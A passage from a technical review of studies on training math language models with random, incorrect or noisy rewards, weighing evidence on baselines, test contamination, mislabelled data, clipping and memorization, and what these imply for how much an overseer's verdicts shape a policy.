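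The 2025 questions did not exist when developers collected data for any of the models in the study. On these questions, ground-truth rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 questions are less like what Qwen learned in pretraining, which would leave little for spurious rewards to bring out.

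One question is worth 3.3 points on a test of this size, so a gain of 10.2 points means about three more questions solved per attempt, and a gain of 4.5 means between one and two. No single comparison on either test is strong evidence. The drop in gains from the 2024 test to the 2025 test is more convincing because it affected the spurious rewards as a group, but it has at least two possible causes. The older questions may have been in Qwen's pretraining data, or the newer ones may have required methods the model was worse at. Gains on the 2025 test were lower for all the models, including those trained on accurate rewards, so leaked questions may not fully explain the drop.

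### What premise 1 can claim

The study supports a much narrower premise than the original one. After 300 steps of GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, random verdicts gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three-quarters of the improvement that accurate verdicts gave it on MATH-500, and about two-thirds on AIME 2024. Of the ten models in the main comparison, random verdicts clearly helped only the two Qwen mathematics models. Incorrect labels improved all four Qwen2.5 models, but the claim about them rests on comparing runs on different problems.

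All the tests were in mathematics, with answers a program could check. No model had more than about eight billion parameters. A training run of one day on eight processors is short by commercial developers' standards. The results are not direct evidence about rewards for working code, sound medical advice or completed tasks.

"Nearly as well" also refers only to the average accuracy of single attempts. By step 150, the policy trained on ground-truth rewards used Python code in about 50% of its MATH-500 responses, down from 65% before training, while the policy trained on random rewards used it in about 80%. The accuracy of the verdicts therefore greatly affected how the model worked, and the test score revealed only part of this effect. The study also did not test whether the policy trained on incorrect labels had learned to give those wrong answers to its training problems. If it had, the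 overseer would have taught it false beliefs that a test on other problems could not detect.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

Later experiments disagree about the size of the effect and which models show it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards, again assigned by a fair coin, can improve models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters from Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ, a line of reasoning models from Qwen's developers. They conclude that the gains do not depend on any one model or dataset, which conflicts with what Shao and colleagues found for Llama. The choice of Llama models may account for some of the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's outputs and so may reason differently from the start. Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH-500, so their results extend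 the finding to more models but do little to show that it holds on new problems.

Chen and colleagues report that in experiments by Oertell and colleagues, training on random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains reported elsewhere to quirks of the training algorithm and the evaluation.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* describes a closer replication that assigned rewards by a fair coin flip, by incorrect majority-vote labels, or by a fully inverted rule that accepted every wrong answer and no right ones. It found that only correct rewards brought stable gains on unseen problems, which agrees with the AIME 2025 results. Together, the two studies suggest that random rewards can raise scores on familiar tests without making a model better at mathematics in general.

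Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardized evaluations of the same base models. They argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least outperform its own base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples. They object to the starting score of 49.4%, from which Shao and colleagues measured every MATH-500 gain for their main model.

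## Disputes over baselines, leaked test problems and mislabelled data

Shao and colleagues measured gains from a starting score of 49.4%, which is low for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the gains may be due more to a poor baseline evaluation than to training. Other researchers have since found signs that the model saw many of the test problems during pretraining and that some labels in the "incorrect" training set were correct.

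### Understated baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven prominent papers and found that most reported such low starting scores that the true improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model did worse than its base model had done in an official or standardized test. Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary faults in testing, such as software that misses a correct answer in an unexpected format, an unsuitable sampling temperature, or a length limit that cuts responses short. A developer can correct these faults without training the model.

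The standardized evaluation that they used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives 64.3% on MATH-500, and two other research projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, reported scores within a point of that. (The 55.4% that Qwen's developers published is for the full MATH test, so it is not directly comparable.)

*Reasoning or Memorization?* points to a likely cause. It reports tests of models with and without the official chat template, a set of markers and instructions that presents a question as a turn in a conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had not learned to work with such templates, scored 50.6% with the template, close to Shao and colleagues' figure, and 72.2% without it. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to work with them, and adding the template lowered its score by only 4.8 points. Any training that taught models to handle the template could therefore improve the scores of Qwen's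 base models much more than this Llama model's, which may explain part of the difference between the two families.

A higher baseline considerably increases the share of the gain that depends on correct rewards. After 300 training steps, Shao and colleagues' model scored 78.5% with accurate rewards and 70.8% with random ones. The table shows the gain in each case from four possible baselines.

| Score before training | Gain, accurate rewards | Gain, random rewards | Correctness-dependent share |
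|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% (Shao and colleagues) | 29.1 | 21.4 | 26% |
| 64.3% (standardized evaluation) | 14.2 | 6.5 | 54% |
| 68.5% (no template, average of 16 attempts) | 10.0 | 2.3 | 77% |
| 72.2% (no template, most probable token at each step) | 6.3 | −1.4 | 122% |

Measured from the highest baseline, 300 steps of training on random rewards achieved slightly less than removing the template would have. The 122% is imprecise, because a gain of 6.3 points on 500 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. But the share is above half for every baseline except the original.

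It is fair to object that these calculations combine scores from different test set-ups. The original gains would stand if a better test would have raised the trained models' scores as much as the base model's, but that is unlikely here. Removing the template raised the base model's score by 21.6 points, and the same increase would take the model trained on accurate rewards from 78.5% to above 100%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that its developers had trained to hold conversations, scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it. Training seems to remove most of the template's effect, so a correction should apply mainly to the score before training. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish their trained models and individual test responses, which would settle such questions.

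The same correction applies to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Training with ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect labels brought it to an average of 72.2%, but the untrained model scores 67.6% without the template. That reduces the average gain from 30.6 points to 4.6.

None of this explains why random rewards should help a model handle a template, and the model still improves under the original test conditions. But if a better prompt could have produced most of the gain, it is weak evidence of how an overseer's verdicts affect reasoning. Correcting the baseline also reduces the gain from accurate rewards from 29 points to between 6 and 14.

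### Leaked test problems

The scores without a template may themselves be too high, because the model appears to have memorized many of the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper from Fudan University and two other institutions, tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, and Llama 2.4%.

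One of the problems is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question from an opening that did not mention 2²⁴, then solved it. Llama continued the same opening with a different question, about divisors.

Predictable wording cannot easily explain the result, because Qwen failed the same test on newer problems. It completed none of the 100 problems in a May 2025 release of LiveMathBench, a regularly updated collection of mathematics questions. On the AIME, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. It also answered four of the 30 AIME questions from 2024 correctly whether it saw the whole question or only the first 40%. This is evidence that leakage is one reason Shao and colleagues' spurious rewards helped much less on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one.

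The template also seems to suppress recall. When the team wrapped the incomplete MATH-500 problems in it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate of correct answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. A model that learns to cope with the template could therefore recall memorized solutions again, which would raise its test score without improving its mathematics. So the low baseline and the leaked problems may be two aspects of the same effect.

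The team built a benchmark called RandomCalculation to test the effect of the rewards on problems whose answers could not have leaked. A program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, then repeatedly joins two expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It produced 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing.

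Many of the answers are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, which the model almost never matches exactly. A reward of 1 or 0 made training unstable, so the team used a graded reward. For a response a and a correct answer b, it is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, a response of 200.5 earns about 0.75, a response of 210 earns 0.475, and a response of 500 earns nothing.

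With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on both sets, and its average reward eventually exceeded the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and wrong majority-vote labels produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems and none on ten-step problems. When the team inverted the reward, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never surpassed the best of its 16 attempts from before training.

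The team concludes that leakage, not mathematical strength, explains Qwen's gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. It requires long, exact arithmetic, while MATH-500 often requires choosing a method. Its reward also depends on how close each answer is, so the advantage of correct rewards over random ones may be larger than it would be with rewards of only 1 or 0. A more direct test would compare gains on the MATH-500 problems that Qwen could complete with gains on those it could not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which looks for signs of memorization inside the model, treats every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what such a comparison would need to establish.

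The team also compared the wording of responses before and after training, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. The team interprets this gap as evidence that the model was retrieving memorized solutions. But correct rewards produced a similar gap, 0.56 against about 0.2, so the type of problem may explain most of it.

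Chen and colleagues reply to the charge of contamination that none of their training datasets appear among the sources that Qwen's developers list for Qwen2.5-Math. But the evidence of leakage concerns test problems, such as those in MATH-500, rather than those training datasets. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reply in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They obtained large but unstable gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic with some OLMo 2 checkpoints, so leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation for every model.

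Contamination is still a serious problem for the evidence as a whole. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and they warn that contamination threatens every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Newer models may also be contaminated, since Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem.

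### Labels that were not wrong

Leakage and low baselines affect all the rewards that Shao and colleagues tested, but another criticism applies only to their incorrect-label reward. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognize the same answer in a different form.

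Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. They asked the language model GPT-5 Pro for every correct answer to each problem, compared the labels with those answers using mathematical software, and had GPT-5 judge whether differently written answers were equivalent. They inspected 100 of its judgments by hand, revised its instructions to prevent the errors they found, and repeated this until a new sample of 100 contained no errors. In total they removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 problems.

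The 16.4% could be too high or too low. If GPT-5 Pro gave a wrong answer that matched the label, the procedure removed a wrong label. But if only 16.4% of the original labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Some correct labels may therefore have survived the cleaning, and if so, training on purely wrong labels would probably do even worse than Zhu and Kang found.

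Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set with GRPO for about 600 steps. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. Training with format rewards, which can be computed without knowing the answers, did as well as training on the cleaned set or up to 5.6 points better. When Zhu and Kang varied the proportion of wrong labels, the average drop in score across the tests grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, with no threshold below which errors were harmless.

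Shao and colleagues measured a loss of only 5.0 points on MATH-500. Removing the correct labels may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because Shao and colleagues also stopped training after 300 steps. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the policy trained on wrong labels peaked at about step 200 and then declined, while the one trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. A run on the original, uncleaned labels for the same 600 steps would separate the effect of cleaning the labels from that of training longer.

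Zhu and Kang also replaced the answer to each problem with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Training on these labels lowered the model's scores by 6.7 to 27.8 points, even though they stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. An overseer that assigns rewards by coin toss accepts half of all responses, including half of the correct ones. If it instead checks responses against a random label, such as 617 for a problem whose correct answer is 42, it accepts only those that answer 617. Most groups contain no such response and so do not change the policy. When a response does match, the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever mistake produced it.

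Zhu and Kang call the earlier claims of robustness to bad data "invalid", but their objection does not apply to random rewards, which use no labels. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to different kinds of error, since studies that found training robust had often reversed verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang's wrong labels follow the model's own mistakes. This difference may also explain why none of the five modified versions of GRPO that Zhu and Kang tried repaired the damage. With half the labels wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One corrects for a known error rate but failed even with the true rate, probably because it assumes that errors do not depend on the question.

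### What the policy learned from wrong labels

During training, the policy given wrong labels earned 149% more reward on average than the policy given correct ones. It therefore matched its answer key about two and a half times as often as the other policy matched its own.

The average reward was high partly because the wrong labels were the base model's own most common answers, so it does not by itself prove that the policy learned anything from them. The decline after step 200 is better evidence. In the same set-up, training on format rewards quickly improved the score, which then stayed stable, whereas with wrong labels the score improved and then fell. The decline must therefore have come from which answers the overseer accepted.

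Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The policy starts out giving a wrong answer often, receives a reward for it, gives it more often and tries fewer alternatives. The entropy of its outputs, which measures how varied they are, was 9% lower on average than under correct labels. Its responses were also shorter, falling from 1,343 tokens to 932 on AIME problems.

The loss of variety shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The policy trained on wrong labels beat the base model with one attempt each, but scored up to 6.1 points lower with more. The policy trained on correct labels scored 4.6 to 16.6 points higher than all the others, whatever the number of attempts.

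A single-attempt score can easily miss this kind of damage. Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly in 22 of 64 attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 30. Its most common answer is wrong, but it has a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts. If training on the wrong answer reduces the correct responses to 2 in 64, that chance falls to 22%. The most common answer is still wrong, so a test that counts only that answer would show no change.

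The results for random numbers and for the model's own mistakes also come close to a disagreement test. Both overseers were wrong about nearly every problem, yet one left the policy above the base model on single attempts and the other left it far below. Which wrong answers an overseer rewards can therefore greatly affect the policy, even when no correct answer earns a reward. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs differed in length.

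### Human errors in database queries

Wrong answers generated by a model might be unusually harmful, so Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. They used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions in ordinary language into SQL queries. For each of 600 randomly chosen training examples, one of the researchers proposed corrections and another checked them. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

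They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and two from the Qwen family, and they ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters. The overseer ran each query and accepted it if it returned the same result as the reference query. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones, on a separate test whose errors other reviewers had corrected.

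This is the strongest evidence against extending premise 1 beyond small mathematics models, because it involves realistic errors, a practical task and much larger models, and the harm was consistent across developers. It does not give a correctness-dependent share, because 38% of the original examples needed no correction and so the overseer was still quite informative.

### What survives of premise 1

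On MATH-500, with the original template and 300 steps of training, random rewards bring Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the way to the score it reaches with accurate rewards. The critics do not refute this result, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* reproduced its main pattern. But without the template, the untrained model can match or nearly match the random-reward score, and it has partly memorized the test. For the Qwen2.5 models, premise 1 therefore holds mainly as a claim about recovering performance that a poor prompt had hidden.

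The premise is weaker still when it relies on incorrect labels. After longer training on a cleaner set, incorrect labels helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B no more than a check for the right format did, and they reduced the range of problems it could solve in several attempts. Shao and colleagues' own results already contradicted the premise for Llama models, and human labelling errors clearly harmed the larger Llama model that Zhu and Kang trained. Some OLMo 2 checkpoints remain a real but unstable exception for random rewards.

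The criticisms do not show that accurate rewards teach a model much. On MATH-500, accurate rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points whatever the baseline, and some of that advantage could also come from better recall. But premise 2 requires cases in which changing the judgments hardly changes the policy, and Zhu and Kang's wrong labels changed the policy's accuracy, response length and variety of answers.

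## Explanations of improvement under uninformative rewards

Training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, even though those rewards carry no information about which responses are right. Even if a poor prompt had been hiding much of that performance, something in the training must have moved the policy towards recovering it.

Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO penalizes responses as well as rewarding them. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a model that mostly answers correctly improves because most of its random rewards go to correct answers. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct and eight of the 16 are rewarded at random. On average, six of the correct responses are rewarded and six are not. Rewarded responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the pushes toward and away from correct responses cancel out. The same is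 true of any other feature of a response, so without clipping the expected update under random rewards is zero.

Individual runs still change the model, because each one receives its own sequence of coin tosses. But runs with different seeds should drift in different directions, some getting better at mathematics and some getting worse. A consistent gain across seeds seems to require an effect that doesn't average out across runs.

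### How clipping favours common tokens

In 2025, Shao and colleagues conjectured that the improvement under uninformative rewards comes from clipping, but the abstract of their 2026 conference version presents clipping as the explanation.

GRPO samples a batch of responses and then updates the policy on that batch several times (eight times in this study). At each update it computes, for every token, the ratio r of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the batch. It then maximizes

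min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the response's advantage, ε is the clip width, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a positive advantage raises a token's probability until r reaches 1.2, and a negative advantage lowers it until r reaches 0.8. Beyond those limits the token gets no further push in that direction.

Suppose that r for some token has risen to 1.25, which can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update aimed at one token also moves others. If the token's response has a positive advantage, the token now gets no push, but if the advantage is negative, it still gets pushed down. Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages balance on average, so the average push is zero inside the limits but downward at 1.25. Below 0.8 the average push is upward for the same reason, so clipping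 moves r back towards the range between the limits.

How this affects a token depends on how common it is:

| Probability when sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the common token, like any token with a probability above about 83%, never reaches its upper limit. Clipping can push such a token's probability back up after a fall but never back down after a rise. For the rare token, clipping starts to counteract a rise as soon as the probability has gained 0.004. Over many rounds, this difference should concentrate the policy on what it already did most often. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the average probability of the tokens in the policy's responses rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

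The lower limit complicates this, because it also stops the probability of rare tokens from falling further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two limits separately under random rewards. In a simplified model of training, the upper limit makes the policy's outputs less varied and the lower limit makes them more varied. Neither effect holds for every possible policy, because both depend on pretrained language models putting most of the probability on a few tokens. Which effect is larger depends on how often each limit applies, and a developer can set the two limits independently.

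### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged the batch used for each update until it covered the whole round, or shrank the round until it fitted in one update. The last two leave only one update per round, so the policy being updated is still the one that wrote the responses, r is always 1, and clipping has no effect. Over 650 steps, none of the three reproduced the steady improvement seen with clipping.

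This supports the clipping account less strongly than it appears to. The two methods that changed the batch sizes also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. If a step is one round, as in the main runs, their 650 steps contained as many updates as about 81 ordinary steps. Random rewards were slow to work even with clipping, so these runs may have been too short to show a gain. Switching clipping off in the code kept the number of updates the same, but the results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. Clipping may therefore make the gain more reliable without being necessary for it.

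### Code-style reasoning

Strengthening a model's common behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good. Shao and colleagues found a plausible candidate in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses before training, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, predicted every digit of the output (10.816653826391969), and then gave the correct exact answer, 3√13.

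Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Most of the spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more gradually, eventually to 95.6%.

At step 150 of the random-reward run, the model solved 78 more of the 500 problems than it had before training. Of that gain, 64 came from the 142 problems on which it had switched from words to code, where its accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, so the model was using code more often but had not become better at it.

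Other changes could have accompanied the switch to code, so Shao and colleagues also increased code use directly. Forcing every response to begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code in over 99% of its answers after 20 steps and improved its score at least as much as the forced sentence did. These results show that using more code can raise this model's scores, although the untrained model scores higher still, at 72.2%, without the chat template.

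Code explains only part of the improvement. When responses containing Python earned no reward, format rewards no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect labels still produced the full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on harder tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also have reduced repetition.

The account fits the failures in some other models. The Llama instruction models and the base OLMo 2 model wrote no code at all, so there was none to amplify, and spurious rewards almost never helped them. The account fits the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B less well. That model used code in 92.2% of its responses, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without, so reinforcing its most common method should not have helped. Shao and colleagues do not list random rewards among those that clearly improved this model, but their summary figure shows that random rewards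 raised its score by at least 16 points. Something other than code must have improved, perhaps the model's handling of the chat template.

### The reply from entropy and model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping is too weak to cause the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about one token in a thousand. Under their assumptions, the expected absolute size of the ordinary advantage term in the GRPO objective is at least about 17 times larger than that of the correction made by the upper clipping limit.

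But comparing absolute sizes ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary term points one way as often as the other, so its cumulative effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while that of a consistent push grows in proportion to the number of updates. If the ratio were 17 and the correction always pointed the same way, its cumulative effect would overtake the ordinary term's after 17², or 289, updates, or about 36 rounds. The ratio may be much higher and the correction less consistent, but the bound alone does not rule out clipping as an explanation.

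Chen and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without, using nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues. The model often improved without clipping, and it got worse in some runs with clipping. Narrowing the clip width to 0.15 or 0.1 made little difference. Successful runs still levelled off at about 70% on MATH-500, and others still failed.

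The policy's entropy, however, fell with clipping and rose without it. In their theory, entropy rises without clipping when the policy already strongly favours some responses. In a simplified case with two possible responses, random updates without clipping raise entropy on average if the more likely response has a probability above 82.4%, and lower it if the probability is below that. Of 500 training problems they examined, 358 met the condition for a rise.

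Lower entropy can improve accuracy without any information about correctness. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 50% and each of two wrong answers with probability 25%. Squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the distribution more peaked and raises the right answer to 67%. But if the right answer starts at 30% and the wrong ones at 45% and 25%, the same operation lowers it to 25%. Park and colleagues regard this sharpening as the consistent driver of training on random rewards and report it across many model families. Chen and colleagues deny that it drives the gains, because accuracy rose in some runs while entropy rose, and in other runs, on harder problems, accuracy fluctuated or fell while entropy fell. The two positions are partly compatible, because clipping may sharpen most models but help only those whose existing habits tend to produce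 right answers, and accuracy can also rise through another mechanism.

Chen and colleagues propose that a model's strength determines whether it benefits from random rewards. In a group of G responses of which n are correct, accurate rewards give the correct responses a total of n(G − n)/G in rewards above the group mean. They define the damage done by random rewards as the shortfall from this total. The average damage is also n(G − n)/G, and its variance is a quarter of that. For 12 correct responses out of 16, the average damage is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. For 8 out of 16, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. The damage is therefore smaller and less variable for a model that is right most of the time than for one that is right half the time.

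This analysis explains why training on random rewards is steadier for strong models, but not why it improves them. The average damage equals the benefit of accurate rewards, so correct responses get no net encouragement however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with four correct responses out of 16 suffers the same average damage as one with 12. Chen and colleagues distinguish strong models from weak ones by showing that more of the damage in strong models comes from rejecting correct responses than from accepting wrong ones, but the total is the same. Mao and colleagues also found that two checkpoints gained different amounts from identical responses and rewards, which the analysis cannot explain.

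Evidence from other models supports a link between a model's strength and its improvement under random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training collapsed at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Both R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B improved even when trained on old AIME problems, which were too hard for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to benefit from. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less than the 7B version.

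Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination cannot explain gains in the Llama and QwQ families. They call both families uncontaminated in an appendix, but this contradicts their statement in the main text that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The distilled model also had to finish its answers within 8,192 tokens, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to finish within that limit.

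### Retrieval of memorized answers

Qwen can complete MATH-500 problems from their opening words, which suggests that random rewards might strengthen its recall of memorized problems rather than its reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for this effect in the model's internals by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. It counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if training did not change the result.

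The first evidence comes from perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to a text. As the model trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. It was becoming more certain of the answers but worse at modelling the questions, which would fit a shortcut from question to stored answer. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

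The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, restored more than copying the attention blocks. The effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Two other methods, a classifier that tried to separate leaked from stable problems and a model of how activations change across layers, also suggested that processing of the two kinds of problem diverges at layers 18 to 20. The researchers infer that these layers trigger retrieval and later ones adapt to the result.

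Interventions on the trained model tested whether those layers matter. Restoring the feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values before training reduced accuracy on leaked MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%. Restoring those in layers 21 and 22 reduced it by six points. Accuracy on stable problems barely changed. On LiveMathBench, whose problems the model had probably not seen, accuracy stayed at 70% in every version of the test.

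The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the base model solved 78% of the leaked problems in this test, even though it had supposedly got them wrong. Many of them must be problems that it can often solve but happened to miss once. Training therefore added about 20 points, and restoring the weights removed 12 of them. Any disturbance to a model may also affect problems near the edge of its ability more than those it solves reliably, regardless of why it can solve them. LiveMathBench is the better control because the problems the model improved on there should also be borderline.

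The researchers also scaled the activity of ten neurons in layer 18 up or down, which changed accuracy on contaminated data by +4.4 or −3.8 points and had no systematic effect on clean data. In another test, they halved the activity of 50 neurons only on prompts that a classifier at layer 19 flagged as suspicious. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then failed 19 of the 128. The classifier flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and none of 100 LiveMathBench problems.

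That is good evidence that some of the gain depends on a mechanism specific to contaminated problems, but not that most of it does, since 109 of the 128 successes survived. The study attributes the small improvement on LiveMathBench to better formatting and latent ability, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Its evidence is also limited to Qwen models, although layers 18 to 20 mattered in the 1.5-billion-parameter version as well.

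Retrieval would also be an incomplete explanation, because it identifies what training strengthened but not why random rewards would strengthen it. If the model is already likely to recall an answer, clipping could amplify recall just as it could amplify the use of code, so the two accounts are compatible.

Mao and colleagues found evidence that random rewards can strengthen something more general than stored answers. They trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on prompts that had random tokens in place of the questions, so there was no problem to solve or answer to recall. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on held-out problems. When the entire prompt was random, no run scored above 23%. The best run is a poor guide to the average, but both conditions had 32 runs, so picking the best cannot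 explain the difference between them. Training seems to have strengthened the model's response to a request for mathematics.

### Consequences for oversight

On any of these accounts, people other than the overseer shape the policy. If clipping drives the change, the developer who chooses the clip width and the number of updates per batch influences which behaviours persist. This is also true with accurate rewards, since Park and colleagues could raise or lower entropy in ordinary RLVR by adjusting the two clipping limits. If training retrieves memorized answers or favours code, much of the influence comes from whoever chose the pretraining data. An overseer who sees scores improve could easily attribute to their own verdicts an improvement that came from the pretrained model and the training algorithm.

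Informative rewards could still shape training even if these explanations are right. The explanations describe what remains when the effects of the rewards cancel out, which happens only because random rewards are unrelated to the responses. Chen and colleagues' bound, offered as an argument against the clipping explanation, implies that the ordinary advantage term is much larger than the clipping term. Once rewards correlate with some feature of the responses, the advantage term pushes the model consistently toward or away from that feature and can outweigh the algorithm's bias. This happened with code, which by step 150 had become more common under random rewards but less common under accurate ones, with the same clipping and base model.

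Gains from random rewards therefore undermine premise 2 more than they support it. They show that a policy can improve without guidance, but an overseer's guidance may still produce a different policy, even if the two score similarly.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain. According to Chen and colleagues, that study used a learning rate one-fifth as high as Shao and colleagues did and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens.

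The most useful experiment would train many seeds with and without clipping, keep the number of updates equal, and report the average as well as the best run. If clipping causes the improvement, the average gain should disappear without it, even if a few lucky runs still do well. If the average gain remains, it must have another cause. For example, a base model held back by a poor prompt may have more ways to improve than to get worse, so even undirected changes help on average.

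Training with only one clipping limit at a time would test the role of entropy. The upper limit alone should sharpen the policy, while the lower limit alone should make it more varied. If performance improved equally in both cases, that would be evidence against sharpening as the cause.

Changing the numbers in the test problems would help to explain a policy's gain, which should disappear if the policy is retrieving stored answers but mostly remain if it has learned to rely on code. Shao and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers change, but stops using code when the same problem is retold as a different story. This suggests that the model memorized kinds of problems and how to solve them, not just individual answers.

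Finally, researchers could restore layers 18 to 20 in a policy trained on accurate rewards. If its accuracy on the leaked problems fell just as much, retrieval would be part of RLVR's effect on this model under any reward, and the gain from accurate rewards would have to be discounted as much as the gain from random ones.

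## Why random errors in the reward mostly average out

A coin toss is the extreme case of a corrupted reward. Many overseers make mistakes but still do better than chance, and several experiments have found that even frequent mistakes of this kind barely reduce a policy's performance. Averaging could explain this result if the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. Such errors weaken the signal in each verdict, but training averages over enough verdicts to recover it. The experiments therefore may not add support to the argument from corrupted rewards, which concludes that verdicts transmit little information.

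### What is left of a noisy verdict

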